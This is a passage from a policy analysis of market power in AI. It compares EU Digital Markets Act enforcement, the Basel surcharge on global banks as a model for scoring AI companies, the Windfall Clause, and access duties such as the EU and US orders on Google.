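By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and opened seven non-compliance proceedings. Two ended in fines in April 2025. Apple had to pay €500 million for restricting how app developers told customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their personal data. Each fine was roughly 0.15% of the company's yearly turnover, compared with a maximum of 10%. The Commission closed a third case after Apple changed its practices.

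The other four proceedings were still open. Two of them, both against Google's parent company Alphabet, dated from March 2024 and had already lasted about twice the Act's 12-month target. The DMA therefore saves time mainly in designating gatekeepers. Whether a company has broken a particular duty is still a question of fact, which a well-resourced company can dispute for years. The European Commission also reports that some gatekeepers have adopted approaches that may delay or limit compliance.

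Most enforcement takes place through continuing talks between the Commission, the gatekeepers and the businesses that depend on them, rather than through formal cases. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend for the base of their pyramid. The review credits the Act with some changes. More than 40 companies use the new tools for moving data between services, alternative app stores now run on Apple's devices, and smaller messaging services have begun to connect with WhatsApp. Several rival browsers report more users since phones began to offer a choice of browser.

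This is decent evidence that rivals are using their new rights, but much weaker evidence that the gatekeepers have lost power. Stronger evidence would be something like a lasting fall in their market shares. The Commission says it may develop a more structured framework for assessing the Act's impact, which seems overdue for a law with such precise triggers. It decided against amending the Act for now, despite some gatekeepers' complaints about the cost.

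In April 2025 the Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from its list of designated services because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Meta had taken steps to keep businesses from selling there. The Act requires the Commission to check at least every three years whether each gatekeeper still meets the criteria, so a designation can end without the company winning in court.

### Amazon and Microsoft's cloud services

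The Act has listed cloud computing from the start, but none of the 23 designated services is a cloud service. The annex's method of counting users helps explain why. End users are people who use a provider's cloud services in return for some kind of payment, and business users are companies that run their own cloud services on the provider's infrastructure. Someone who watches a film from a streaming company that rents computing from Amazon is the streaming company's customer, and probably does not count as an end user of Amazon's cloud. The thresholds suit a marketplace or an app store, where businesses and consumers meet, much better than a supplier that consumers don't deal with directly.

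In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU. On 25 June 2026 it announced its preliminary view that it should designate both, although neither meets the thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), both services have a very large turnover, have outpaced their competitors in capacity and investment, and are expensive for customers to leave. The Commission also found that AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when organisations choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems.

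The Open Markets Institute, the campaign group behind *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, welcomed the announcement and accused both companies of locking in customers and shutting out competitors. ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks deterring European investment and innovation* gives Amazon's objection in its title. Foo's *EU targets Amazon Microsoft cloud units Big Tech gatekeeper rules* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and of Gemini, Google's AI model.

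Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point has some merit, because a trigger based on ownership of AI computing capacity would have applied to Google first. When the Commission acts without relying on the numerical thresholds, the result depends partly on which companies it chooses to investigate. Limiting that choice was one of the reasons for using thresholds.

In April 2024 the Commission designated iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, even though it fell below the thresholds. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls the cloud move unprecedented because it does not rest on numbers alone, but it is unprecedented only for cloud computing. iPadOS only just missed the thresholds. It had 11 times the required number of business users, and its end users were just short of the required 45 million and expected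 by the Commission to increase. In the cloud cases the Commission is relying much more heavily on its own judgement, because user counts are a poor measure of a cloud company's power.

The Act sets a 12-month target for such investigations, and that period ended on 18 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported on 2 October that the decision was in draft and that the Commission planned to adopt it in November. Whether it did so is unconfirmed. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply after a final decision.

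Designation would give AI developers some protection from the companies they rent computing from. Amazon, for instance, could not use private data from Anthropic's use of AWS to build competing models. Neither cloud provider could impose disproportionate conditions on customers who want to end their contracts. But legislators wrote many of the duties with consumer platforms in mind, and the duty to offer businesses fair general terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. A third Commission investigation, opened the same day as the other two, is examining whether the existing duties are adequate for cloud computing.

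### How the Act could reach generative AI

Generative AI is not one of the ten types of service the Act covers. EU legislators adopted it in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. During the 2026 review, many respondents asked the Commission to extend the Act to AI. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, says the Commission prefers to use the existing types for now. The duties already apply to an AI feature that is part of a designated service, such as a search engine. A separate AI product may fit one of the other types. The Commission has also opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services access to Android and share its search data.

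Adding a new type of service to the Act would be slow. The Commission would have to carry out a market investigation, which can take up to 18 months, and then propose an amendment that the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to pass. Using an existing type avoids this, and the Commission says it will assess in particular whether some AI services are virtual assistants. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests or questions by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. A chatbot that only writes answers might fall outside this definition, but one that can also book a hotel or search a user's email through another company's software fits it well. AI companies are moving their products in that direction.

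ChatGPT would meet the threshold for end users, but the threshold for business users is less straightforward. For a virtual assistant, business users are the developers who offer an app or a function through it. Companies that pay for access to a model and build it into their own products don't count. The test therefore measures how far ChatGPT has become a gateway to other services. It leaves out OpenAI's role as a supplier of models, although a company that builds its product on OpenAI's model may depend on OpenAI as much as one that offers an app through ChatGPT.

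ChatGPT might also count as a search engine under the DMA, as it now does under the Digital Services Act. But OpenAI introduced web search in ChatGPT in late 2024, so it could not meet the test of three full years above the thresholds until the end of 2027. The Commission could act earlier by using its power to designate companies below the thresholds, but that would require another investigation like those into AWS and Azure.

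If ChatGPT were designated as a virtual assistant, it could not favour OpenAI's own services over similar ones when ranking options for a user. OpenAI would have to give other companies free access to the hardware and software features that its own services use through the assistant, and let users take their data elsewhere. The duty to offer businesses fair general terms would not apply, because it does not cover virtual assistants or cloud services. After a market investigation, the Commission can extend that duty to other types of service without a full amendment, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It could not extend the duty to Nvidia's chips, because the Act lists only online services and software.

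## The case for charging by score: the surcharge on global banks

Under the Digital Markets Act a company either is a gatekeeper or isn't, and a gatekeeper takes on few new duties as it grows. A third view is that governments should instead score each large company on its importance, charge it more as its score rises, and let it decide whether further growth is worth the cost. Regulators have treated the world's most important banks this way since 2016, by making them hold extra capital.

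The argument resembles the usual economic case for taxing pollution. When a very large bank fails, people who never owned a share in it lose jobs and savings, and a bank that expects a government rescue has a reason to take more risks. A charge makes the bank partly account for this harm. The bank also knows better than any official which of its businesses it could shrink most cheaply, so officials don't have to design a remedy. A measurement error should do less damage than under a single threshold, because it makes the charge slightly too high or too low instead of switching a whole set of duties on or off.

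### How the score works

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the rules that bank regulators from the main financial centres have agreed on, sets out the scoring method. The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, and by design excludes how likely that failure is. Five categories each make up 20% of the score.

| Category | Indicators |
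|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (roughly, everything the bank owns, has lent or has promised) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed by and to other financial institutions; securities outstanding |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients; payments; underwriting; trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets without a market price; securities held for trading or sale |

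For each indicator, the Committee compares the bank with a sample that includes at least the 75 largest banks in the world:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for the sample) × 10,000

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 for size. A category score is the average of its indicators, except that underwriting and trading volume each count half as much as the other two in their category. The bank's final score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to the nearest whole point.

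The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because it found in 2013 that this category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of securities.

A bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra common equity, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors do. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sets the amount as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

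| Bucket | Score | Extra common equity | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 250 for cross-border activity, 500 for substitutability, 200 for interconnectedness and 150 for complexity. The average is 280, which puts the bank in bucket 2. With risk-weighted assets of €1 trillion, it would need €15 billion of extra equity.

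The 500 in this example might be the result of the cap. If the bank's substitutability score were really 800, its average without the cap would be 340, and it would be in bucket 3. With the cap, the bank could shrink the businesses behind that score by more than a third without lowering its final score. The cap therefore removes the incentive to shrink where customers would find the bank hardest to replace. The Committee has said it wants to find a way to drop the cap, and a score for AI companies probably shouldn't include one.

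Bucket 5 was empty when the Committee designed the scale, and it still is. To discourage the largest banks from growing further, the Committee set the surcharge for bucket 5 one percentage point above that for bucket 4. If a bank entered bucket 5, the Committee would add a bucket 6 at 4.5%, and it would keep adding buckets in this way so that further growth could always raise a bank's surcharge.

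The surcharge is close to an automatic tier, because a bank's score almost entirely determines its charge. Supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130 or override a result, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. To guard against favouritism, the rules require a stronger justification from a bank's home supervisor when it asks for a lower charge than when it asks for a higher one, and from foreign authorities when they ask for a higher charge than when they ask for a lower one. An AI ladder would need a similar rule for governments that want their own AI companies to win.

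### The latest list

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, publishes the results every November. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that the 2026 list has 29 banks, the same number as the year before, with JPMorgan Chase alone in bucket 4. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. Changes in complexity affected the scores most. In the previous year's list, according to the FSB (2025), Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up and Deutsche Bank moved down.

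A higher score takes effect slowly. The French bank's new bucket reflects its position at the end of 2025, but its 2% requirement starts in January 2028, according to BNP Paribas (2026). That lag is two years, whereas under the Digital Markets Act a company's duties begin about ten months after it meets the threshold.

The surcharge is also less gradual than the argument for it suggests. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs €10 billion of extra equity at a score of 229 and €15 billion at 230. The requirement then stays at €15 billion up to a score of 329. The bank keeps the additional €5 billion and can lend it out, but shareholders expect a higher return than lenders. If the difference is six percentage points, using €5 billion of equity in place of debt costs about €300 million a year, though economists disagree about how much of the difference remains once the bank is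 safer. Smaller steps would solve most of this problem. In 2023 the US Federal Reserve proposed replacing the half-point steps in its own version with steps of 0.1 percentage points.

### The American version

Under Federal Reserve rules, American banks have two scores. The first follows the Basel method and determines which banks owe a surcharge. The second replaces substitutability with a bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money from professional lenders who can quickly withdraw it. Each score produces a surcharge, and the bank must meet the higher one.

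The second score uses fixed coefficients instead of shares. Every billion dollars of total exposures, for example, adds 0.04423 points, so a bank with $4 trillion of exposures gets 177 points for size, however large its rivals are. The Federal Reserve chose coefficients that made the second score roughly twice as high as the first, which produces larger surcharges. JPMorgan's was 4.5% in 2025, compared with 2.5% under Basel.

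Whether a score uses shares or fixed coefficients matters for any attempt to measure power. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the sample's total exposures grew by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024. A bank that grew at the same rate kept the same Basel score for size, because that score measures its share of the total, but under fixed coefficients its points for size would have risen by 69%.

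Shares show how a company compares with its rivals. If every AI company became twice as powerful relative to the rest of society, no share would change. Fixed coefficients would pick up that growth, but also inflation and ordinary economic growth. Fixed amounts go out of date even in banking. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their indicators, and Walker (2026) calculates in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the threshold to €350 billion would cut the number of additional reporting banks by 60%.

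Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that the gap between American and Basel surcharges is now the widest on record, with six US banks facing a higher charge at home. The Federal Reserve plans to change its formula. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expects to finish the new rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

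The Federal Reserve proposes to stop dividing a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets when calculating its score. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support this change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America have raised concerns. This is probably because JPMorgan and Bank of America have much larger risk-weighted assets, so the division lowers their scores.

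A formula leaves less room to argue about individual companies, but the companies then argue about the formula, as they would in AI. Google would prefer a score based on cloud sales, while Amazon and Microsoft would prefer one based on ownership of AI chips.

### Window dressing at the end of the year

The Basel score relies mainly on year-end balance sheets, so a bank can lower its score by reducing its derivatives or short-term lending for a few days in December and building them up again in January. Researchers call this window dressing. A December dip doesn't prove that a bank was trying to lower its score, because clients trade less over the holidays and some countries tax banks on their year-end balance sheets. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers need to compare banks that gain from a lower score with banks that don't.

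Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that euro area banks with an incentive to lower their scores cut back more in the last quarter than other banks did. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is Window Dressing By Banks Systemically Important?*, also found year-end dips in the scores of a large sample of EU banks. They concluded that window dressing could lower a bank's surcharge or keep the bank off the list.

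The Basel Committee then studied data it had gathered from banks and found that window dressing accounts for around half of the year-end contractions, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. This is a large effect, but a study that attributed all of the contraction to window dressing would have overstated the problem by about a factor of two.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed calculating scores from averages over the whole year. It considered monthly and quarterly figures but preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. Three trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence of window dressing. Their objection is hard to accept, because several studies using different data suggest that banks do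 it. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October 2026, together with a consultation on the rest of the method.

AI companies would find some indicators easier to manipulate than others. A company can't get rid of a data centre for the last week of December, but it could time the start of a rental contract or move customers' usage to a partner. Averaging over the year would help, but the figures would lag. If a company's computing capacity doubles every nine months, its average over a year is about a third below its level at the end. The lag wouldn't affect the company's share if everyone grew at the same speed, but it would understate the share of a company that was growing faster than the rest.

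### Whether the surcharge made banks less important

In 2012 the FSB put four banks in bucket 4: Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and JPMorgan. Only JPMorgan is there now, and Deutsche Bank has fallen to bucket 1. The surcharge may be only part of the reason. Deutsche Bank also made heavy losses and gave up much of its trading business, and Chinese banks grew quickly over the same period, which reduced other banks' shares of global banking activity.

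Better evidence comes from comparisons with similar banks that had no surcharge. *The Impact of the Identification of GSIBs on Their Business Model* (Violon, Durant and Toader, 2017) studied 97 large banks from 2005 to 2016 and found that being on the list slowed the growth of a bank's assets. *Does Regulation Only Bite the Less Profitable?* (Goel, Lewrick and Mathur, 2021) found that less profitable banks on the list reduced their importance relative to similar banks outside it, while the more profitable ones kept becoming more important, as their peers did.

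A profitable bank can pay the surcharge and keep growing, which is tolerable because it at least holds more capital against its own failure. The same option would be a serious weakness in AI, because the companies that raise the most concern about concentrated power can probably afford the charge most easily, and some might see control over a transformative technology as worth almost any price.

A government could respond by raising the charge, but it would have to guess how high. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when officials are unsure what it costs companies to cut back, a price works well if harm rises slowly and steadily, but a firm limit works better if harm rises steeply beyond some point. Entrenchment, as Stead and Hobbs use the term, is the second kind of harm, so a charge seems better suited to the middle of a ladder than to the top.

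### A score for AI companies

The same arithmetic is easy to apply to AI. The score could combine five categories, again weighted at 20% each, based on the indicators that come closest to measuring power over AI. The table scores an invented company that rents out the computing capacity it owns but doesn't use.

| Category | What the company's share is a share of | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
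| Computing owned | World AI computing capacity | 20% | 2,000 |
| Computing used | The same total, counted by user | 12% | 1,200 |
| Model sales | Revenue from AI models | 15% | 1,500 |
| Supply to other developers | Computing that AI developers rent | 30% | 3,000 |
| Hard-to-replace services | Essential public services that rely on an AI supplier, weighted by months needed to switch | 8% | 800 |

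The scores add up to 8,500 and average 1,700, which is more than three times the top of JPMorgan's bucket. On the Basel scale, extended upwards as the rules prescribe, the company would be in bucket 16 with a surcharge of 14.5%. An AI score would need its own cutoff and steps, because AI has only a handful of large competitors, compared with dozens in banking.

Averaging is also riskier in AI than in banking. A chipmaker with 80% of one category and nothing in the other four would score 1,600, slightly less than the invented company, although every developer in the world might depend on it. A bank that is large in one category is usually large in the others too, so the average loses less information. A sensible fix would be to charge an AI company according to its average score or a fraction of its highest category score, whichever is greater.

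The Basel Committee's score for global banks suggests that a single number for AI power is feasible, although the AI Power Disparity Index rejects one. Like a measure of AI power, the bank score has to combine quantities with no common scale, such as payments and derivatives. The Committee converted everything into shares and gave the five categories equal weight. Regulators settled on 20% for each category by agreement rather than discovery, and the score has been useful enough to last.

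Scoring companies by their share requires a reliable world total. The bank sample includes institutions from China, the United States and Europe, which all report to their supervisors on the same template. No such reporting system exists for AI. If a large Chinese developer didn't report, the total would be too small and every other company's score would be too high. Even an honest correction by one company would change every company's score, as it does for banks.

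The Basel rules score each banking group as a whole, including its subsidiaries. AI companies exert much of their influence over each other through minority stakes and long contracts, so a cloud company and the developer it finances would get separate scores. The category for supply to other developers captures part of this link, but capturing all of it would require rules about when to count two companies as one.

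### Why capital has no equivalent in AI

The surcharge does two things to a bank. It makes importance more expensive, and it makes the bank less likely to fail, because there is more equity to absorb losses. The Federal Reserve used the second effect to decide how large the charge should be. In *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015), it started from a bank's expected impact on the economy:

expected impact = probability of failure × damage if the bank fails

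A bank whose failure would do twice as much damage as that of a smaller reference bank should hold enough capital to be half as likely to fail, so that the expected damage from each is the same. This gives the calculation a target, although the size of the charge depends on rough estimates of bank losses.

Regulators can't do a similar calculation for AI power, because nobody can say how many dollars would offset an extra 5% of the world's computing capacity. The main fear is what a powerful company, or whoever controls it, could do while it is succeeding. A reserve of money doesn't make such a company weaker, and might make it stronger. A reserve would only help with the narrower danger that a major supplier goes bankrupt and leaves hospitals or government departments without a service. For that, regulators could require a fund large enough to keep the service running while customers switch,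 and its size could rise with the fifth score in the table.

A government could collect the charge as a levy and spend the money on public computing or on the agencies that supervise AI. It could also take the charge in computing time, for instance by requiring a company with a higher score to set aside more of its capacity for universities and small developers. This has the advantage of leaving the company with less capacity for itself, whereas a very profitable company might hardly notice a levy.

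### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) already proposes a rising scale for AI companies. They would sign a binding contract, in advance, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. A company might agree because it will probably never have to pay, and because signing early earns goodwill. The paper's illustrative scale rises with a company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

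| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. If world output is $120 trillion, a company pays nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe 1% of the next $1.08 trillion and 20% of the last $1.2 trillion. That comes to about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

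This design is better than the bank surcharge in two ways. Each rate applies only within its bracket, so there is no sudden jump for a company to avoid. Dividing by world output also shows how large a company is compared with the rest of the economy, without needing data from its rivals or coefficients that go out of date. The revenue category of an AI score could use the same design.

As a response to concentrated power, though, the clause has limits. Payments are based on profit, so a company that spends everything it earns on more computing pays nothing while its power grows. The scale also starts very high and rises slowly. By the time a company earned 2% of world output, it might well be entrenched, and it would still keep nine-tenths of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues set out to share the gains from AI and don't claim that the payments would hold a company back. The payments could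 even add to the company's influence if it chose who received them, so somebody else would have to control the money.

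## The case for access duties as the main response

Supporters of access duties would let a powerful company keep its size but take away its power to decide who may use what it controls. A levy, by contrast, lets the company shut others out as long as it pays. Governments have long imposed access duties on railways, telephone networks and electricity grids, because building a second set of tracks or wires would usually be wasteful.

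Scale seems to have benefits in AI too. Splitting a leading developer into four might produce four companies that each train a worse model. If the developer instead had to serve its rivals as well as it serves itself, everyone would keep the better model and the rivals could build on it. Access duties also deal directly with dependence, which Marciniak considers the main reason to act. A hospital that can't replace its supplier is much safer if the supplier isn't allowed to cut it off or raise the price at will.

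### Why a few large providers may be efficient

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal, while each use of it costs little:

average cost per use = training cost ÷ number of uses + running cost per use

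Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 0.1 cents per use to run, and customers use it 100 billion times. One company can serve them all at 1.1 cents per use. If two companies each train a model and split the customers, the cost rises to 2.1 cents per use. The same model can also do many jobs, and the early leaders hold much of the scarce data, computing and talent. Vipra and Korinek expect strong competition only among models behind the frontier.

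Their main worry is that the company with the best model will take over the markets for products built on it, which could otherwise stay competitive. They want authorities to keep the market open to new developers, and perhaps to regulate the leading ones like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. They see breakup as a last resort. They also see a safety reason to tolerate some concentration, because developers in a close race may release models too early, although a rich monopolist might develop dangerous capabilities faster.

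The cost argument has weakened since 2023. Developers now use much more computing each time a model answers a question, so running costs matter more. If each use in the example cost 5 cents to run, one company could serve the market at 6 cents and two could at 7. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources. Several companies also still compete in the market. In mid-2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models through developers' interfaces, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%.

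A handful of leaders therefore looks more likely than a single one. Products built on the models remain a concern, because a company that has designed its software around one model may find it expensive to switch even when two others are available.

### Five kinds of duty

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose applying the law of networks, platforms and utilities to every layer of AI. Like supporters of the Digital Markets Act, they prefer setting rules in advance to bringing antitrust cases. The possible duties demand different things of a company, and the table gives an example of each.

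| Duty | Chips | Cloud | Model interfaces | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination: treat outsiders like your own business | Allocate scarce chips to all buyers by the same rules | Give rival developers the same priority as your own AI team | Give outside apps the same speed and features as your own | Choose between your own and rival services by the same criteria |
| Interoperability: make your product work with others | Let software written for your chips run on other makers' chips | Let customers move data and programs to another cloud | Use a common request format, so that apps can switch models | Work with apps and devices made by rivals |
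| Data sharing: hand over data that rivals can't collect | Technical specifications | Customers' own usage records | Anonymised feedback on answers | Anonymised queries and clicks |
| Common carriage: serve all comers on published terms | Sell to any lawful buyer | Rent to any lawful customer | Serve any lawful developer | Admit any service that meets the published standard |
| Price control: limit what you charge | Price per chip | Price per hour and for moving data out | Price per unit of text | Commission on purchases |

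Narechania and Sitaraman would require chip designers and manufacturers to serve customers equally, at least while chips are scarce, and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. For data, they suggest federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Every participant, including small companies, would benefit from the improvements to the model.

A company can often get around one of these duties if the others are missing. If a developer must charge its own app and a rival's the same price for its model, it could set a ruinous price for both, since its own payment only moves money from one division to another. Non-discrimination may therefore need price control to work. But Vipra and Korinek point out that regulators rarely know a monopolist's true costs, and that costs in AI change quickly. A cap set too low discourages investment or leads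 the company to cut quality, and one set too high achieves little.

### When a provider would sabotage its customers

A company that sells access to its model and also makes its own apps has a motive to give its customers worse service. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models when this would pay. A single provider sells access through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. It can slow down rivals' requests, limit their length or hold back features. This brings users to its own app but drives away some paying customers, so the provider does it only if

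α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the gain from winning users, where α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own app, S is that app's market share, and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the lost revenue from access, where p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market, η measures how strongly that probability depends on the quality of service, and q is the quality that rivals receive.

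The provider is therefore more tempted to sabotage rivals when its own app has a higher margin, and less tempted when rivals can easily leave. It is also less tempted when access is expensive, because it then loses more money with each customer who leaves. This means a cap on the price of access could make sabotage more attractive, unless somebody also checks the quality of the service.

In a two-period version of the model, the provider treats all its customers well until they have built their products around its AI model, then lets their service deteriorate. A regulator that tested only new services would miss the decline.

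Besanson suggests imposing access duties on a provider when four conditions hold together.

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Customers depend on the model | It accounts for more than 0.5 of the quality of their products |
| The provider competes with them | Score above 0.5 for the breadth of its own products |
| It discriminates | Measured service gap above 0.1; or capability gap × share of customers excluded above 0.2, without adequate transparency |
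| Switching is hard | Score above 0.5 for switching costs |

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. Besanson then applies the conditions to four companies, using data from April 2026.

| Company or business | Service gap implied by the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.27 | Impose duties |
| OpenAI | 0.20 | Impose duties |
| Microsoft | None given | Monitor; it could discriminate, but has opened its Copilot assistant to Anthropic's models |
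| Anthropic: consumer chatbot | About 0.02 | No duties |
| Anthropic: coding tools | None given | Monitor; they compete with tools built on its models |
| Anthropic: restricted cybersecurity model | Not applicable | Conditional; reassess at each release |

Besanson warns that these values are stylised. They rank risks under stated assumptions and do not measure what any company does. Several inputs, including the switching costs, are judgements.

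The numbers are even less reliable than this warning suggests. In the model, the service gap equals the left side of the condition minus the right, divided by a cost factor that Besanson sets at 1. With his values for Google, including 20 equal rivals, the left side is at most 0.084 whatever the market shares, and the right side is at least 0.0375. The gap is therefore at most about 0.05, far below the reported 0.27 and also below the trigger of 0.1.

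The discrimination condition also requires a measured gap, which nobody has measured. Besanson accepts implied gaps for Google and OpenAI but waits for measurements before deciding about Anthropic's coding tools. Those tools also score exactly 0.50 for breadth, which is not above the threshold. The four conditions are a sensible checklist for a regulator, but the classification does not justify imposing duties on anyone.

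### Keeping a model back for safety

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at cybersecurity. Besanson estimates that it was 25% to 40% ahead of Anthropic's generally available model on cybersecurity tests, and that 95% of paying customers had no access. Multiplying the lead by the share of customers without access gives 0.24 to 0.38, which is above the threshold of 0.2. Yet it is reasonable to restrict a model that can break into computer systems.

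Besanson would presume that such a restriction is legitimate if the provider publishes its reasons in advance, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publishes the technical conditions for a wider release, with regular reviews. He finds that Anthropic met these conditions, partly because its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft.

These are good tests of whether a provider is using safety as an excuse to exclude rivals. They don't show whether the danger is real; an outside body would have to test the model to establish that. Even a justified restriction concentrates power further, because it gives a dozen organisations a capability that everyone else lacks. The duties would also apply only when a provider offers some customers a better model than others, so a developer could escape them by keeping its best model for itself, which would concentrate power even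 more.

A common carriage duty to serve every lawful developer can't require an AI company to serve one that uses the model for fraud. Besanson allows exceptions for preventing abuse. The company should probably have to state these exceptions in its published terms and apply them to its own apps.

### The European orders on Google

As a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, Google has had to share search data and open Android to rivals since March 2024. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted two decisions specifying how Google must do this. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes both as legally binding, although this type of proceeding does not lead to fines.

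Google's original offer of search data shows how little an access duty can achieve without detailed terms. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, Google removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and refused to supply AI chatbots. Almost nobody took up the offer, and two years of talks followed.

Google must now supply queries, clicks, views and rankings to qualifying search engines, including chatbots that search the web. A company qualifies if it has offered search in the EU for two years, or is younger and has raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users there and must pass an independent audit before it receives any data. Each company can receive the data for up to five years, with a delay of at least seven days, so that it has a reason to build its own search technology.

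The price covers the extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return on the capital required. Google may add a margin in exceptional cases, such as when the buyer is itself large enough to be a gatekeeper. Recipients cannot use the data to train general-purpose AI models. The order can therefore help a chatbot find better web pages, but it does much less to narrow the gap between Google's models and those of other companies.

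The Android decision deals with distribution. About 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, where Google's Gemini assistant can do things that rival assistants cannot. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on Android lists 11 features that Google must open to rivals free of charge. A rival assistant will be able to respond to a spoken wake word, see what is on the screen with the user's consent, and carry out tasks in other apps. Google must also share any new functions of these features as soon as its own services get them. The main deadline is 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let users have several assistants listening for different wake words.

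Google has challenged both orders at the General Court, arguing that they undermine privacy and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also maintains that Android is already open. A Commission decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it, and Google is due to start sharing the data in January 2027.

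### The American search remedy and WhatsApp

In the United States, a court has also imposed access duties. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he declined to order the sale of the Chrome browser, but required Google to give qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, a one-time copy of parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results. Google must also sell them search results for up to five years while they build their own systems. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal in February.

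The two remedies partly complement each other. A new search engine needs both a list of what is on the web and evidence of which pages people find useful. The American order provides some of both, but its copy of the index will go out of date. The European order provides a continuing supply of user data but no index.

WhatsApp is a simpler case of exclusion. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, announced that companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant would lose access to WhatsApp's business interface after 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said chatbots strained a system it had built for other purposes. In December the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to impose temporary measures. In March Meta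 offered to readmit rival assistants in Europe for 12 months if they paid a fee for each message.

A per-message fee matters much more to a chatbot, which may send dozens of messages in a conversation, than to an airline sending a boarding pass. The dispute therefore moved within months from whether rivals could have access to how much they should pay. An authority that can order access but can't judge a price would have achieved very little.

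### What earlier access orders achieved

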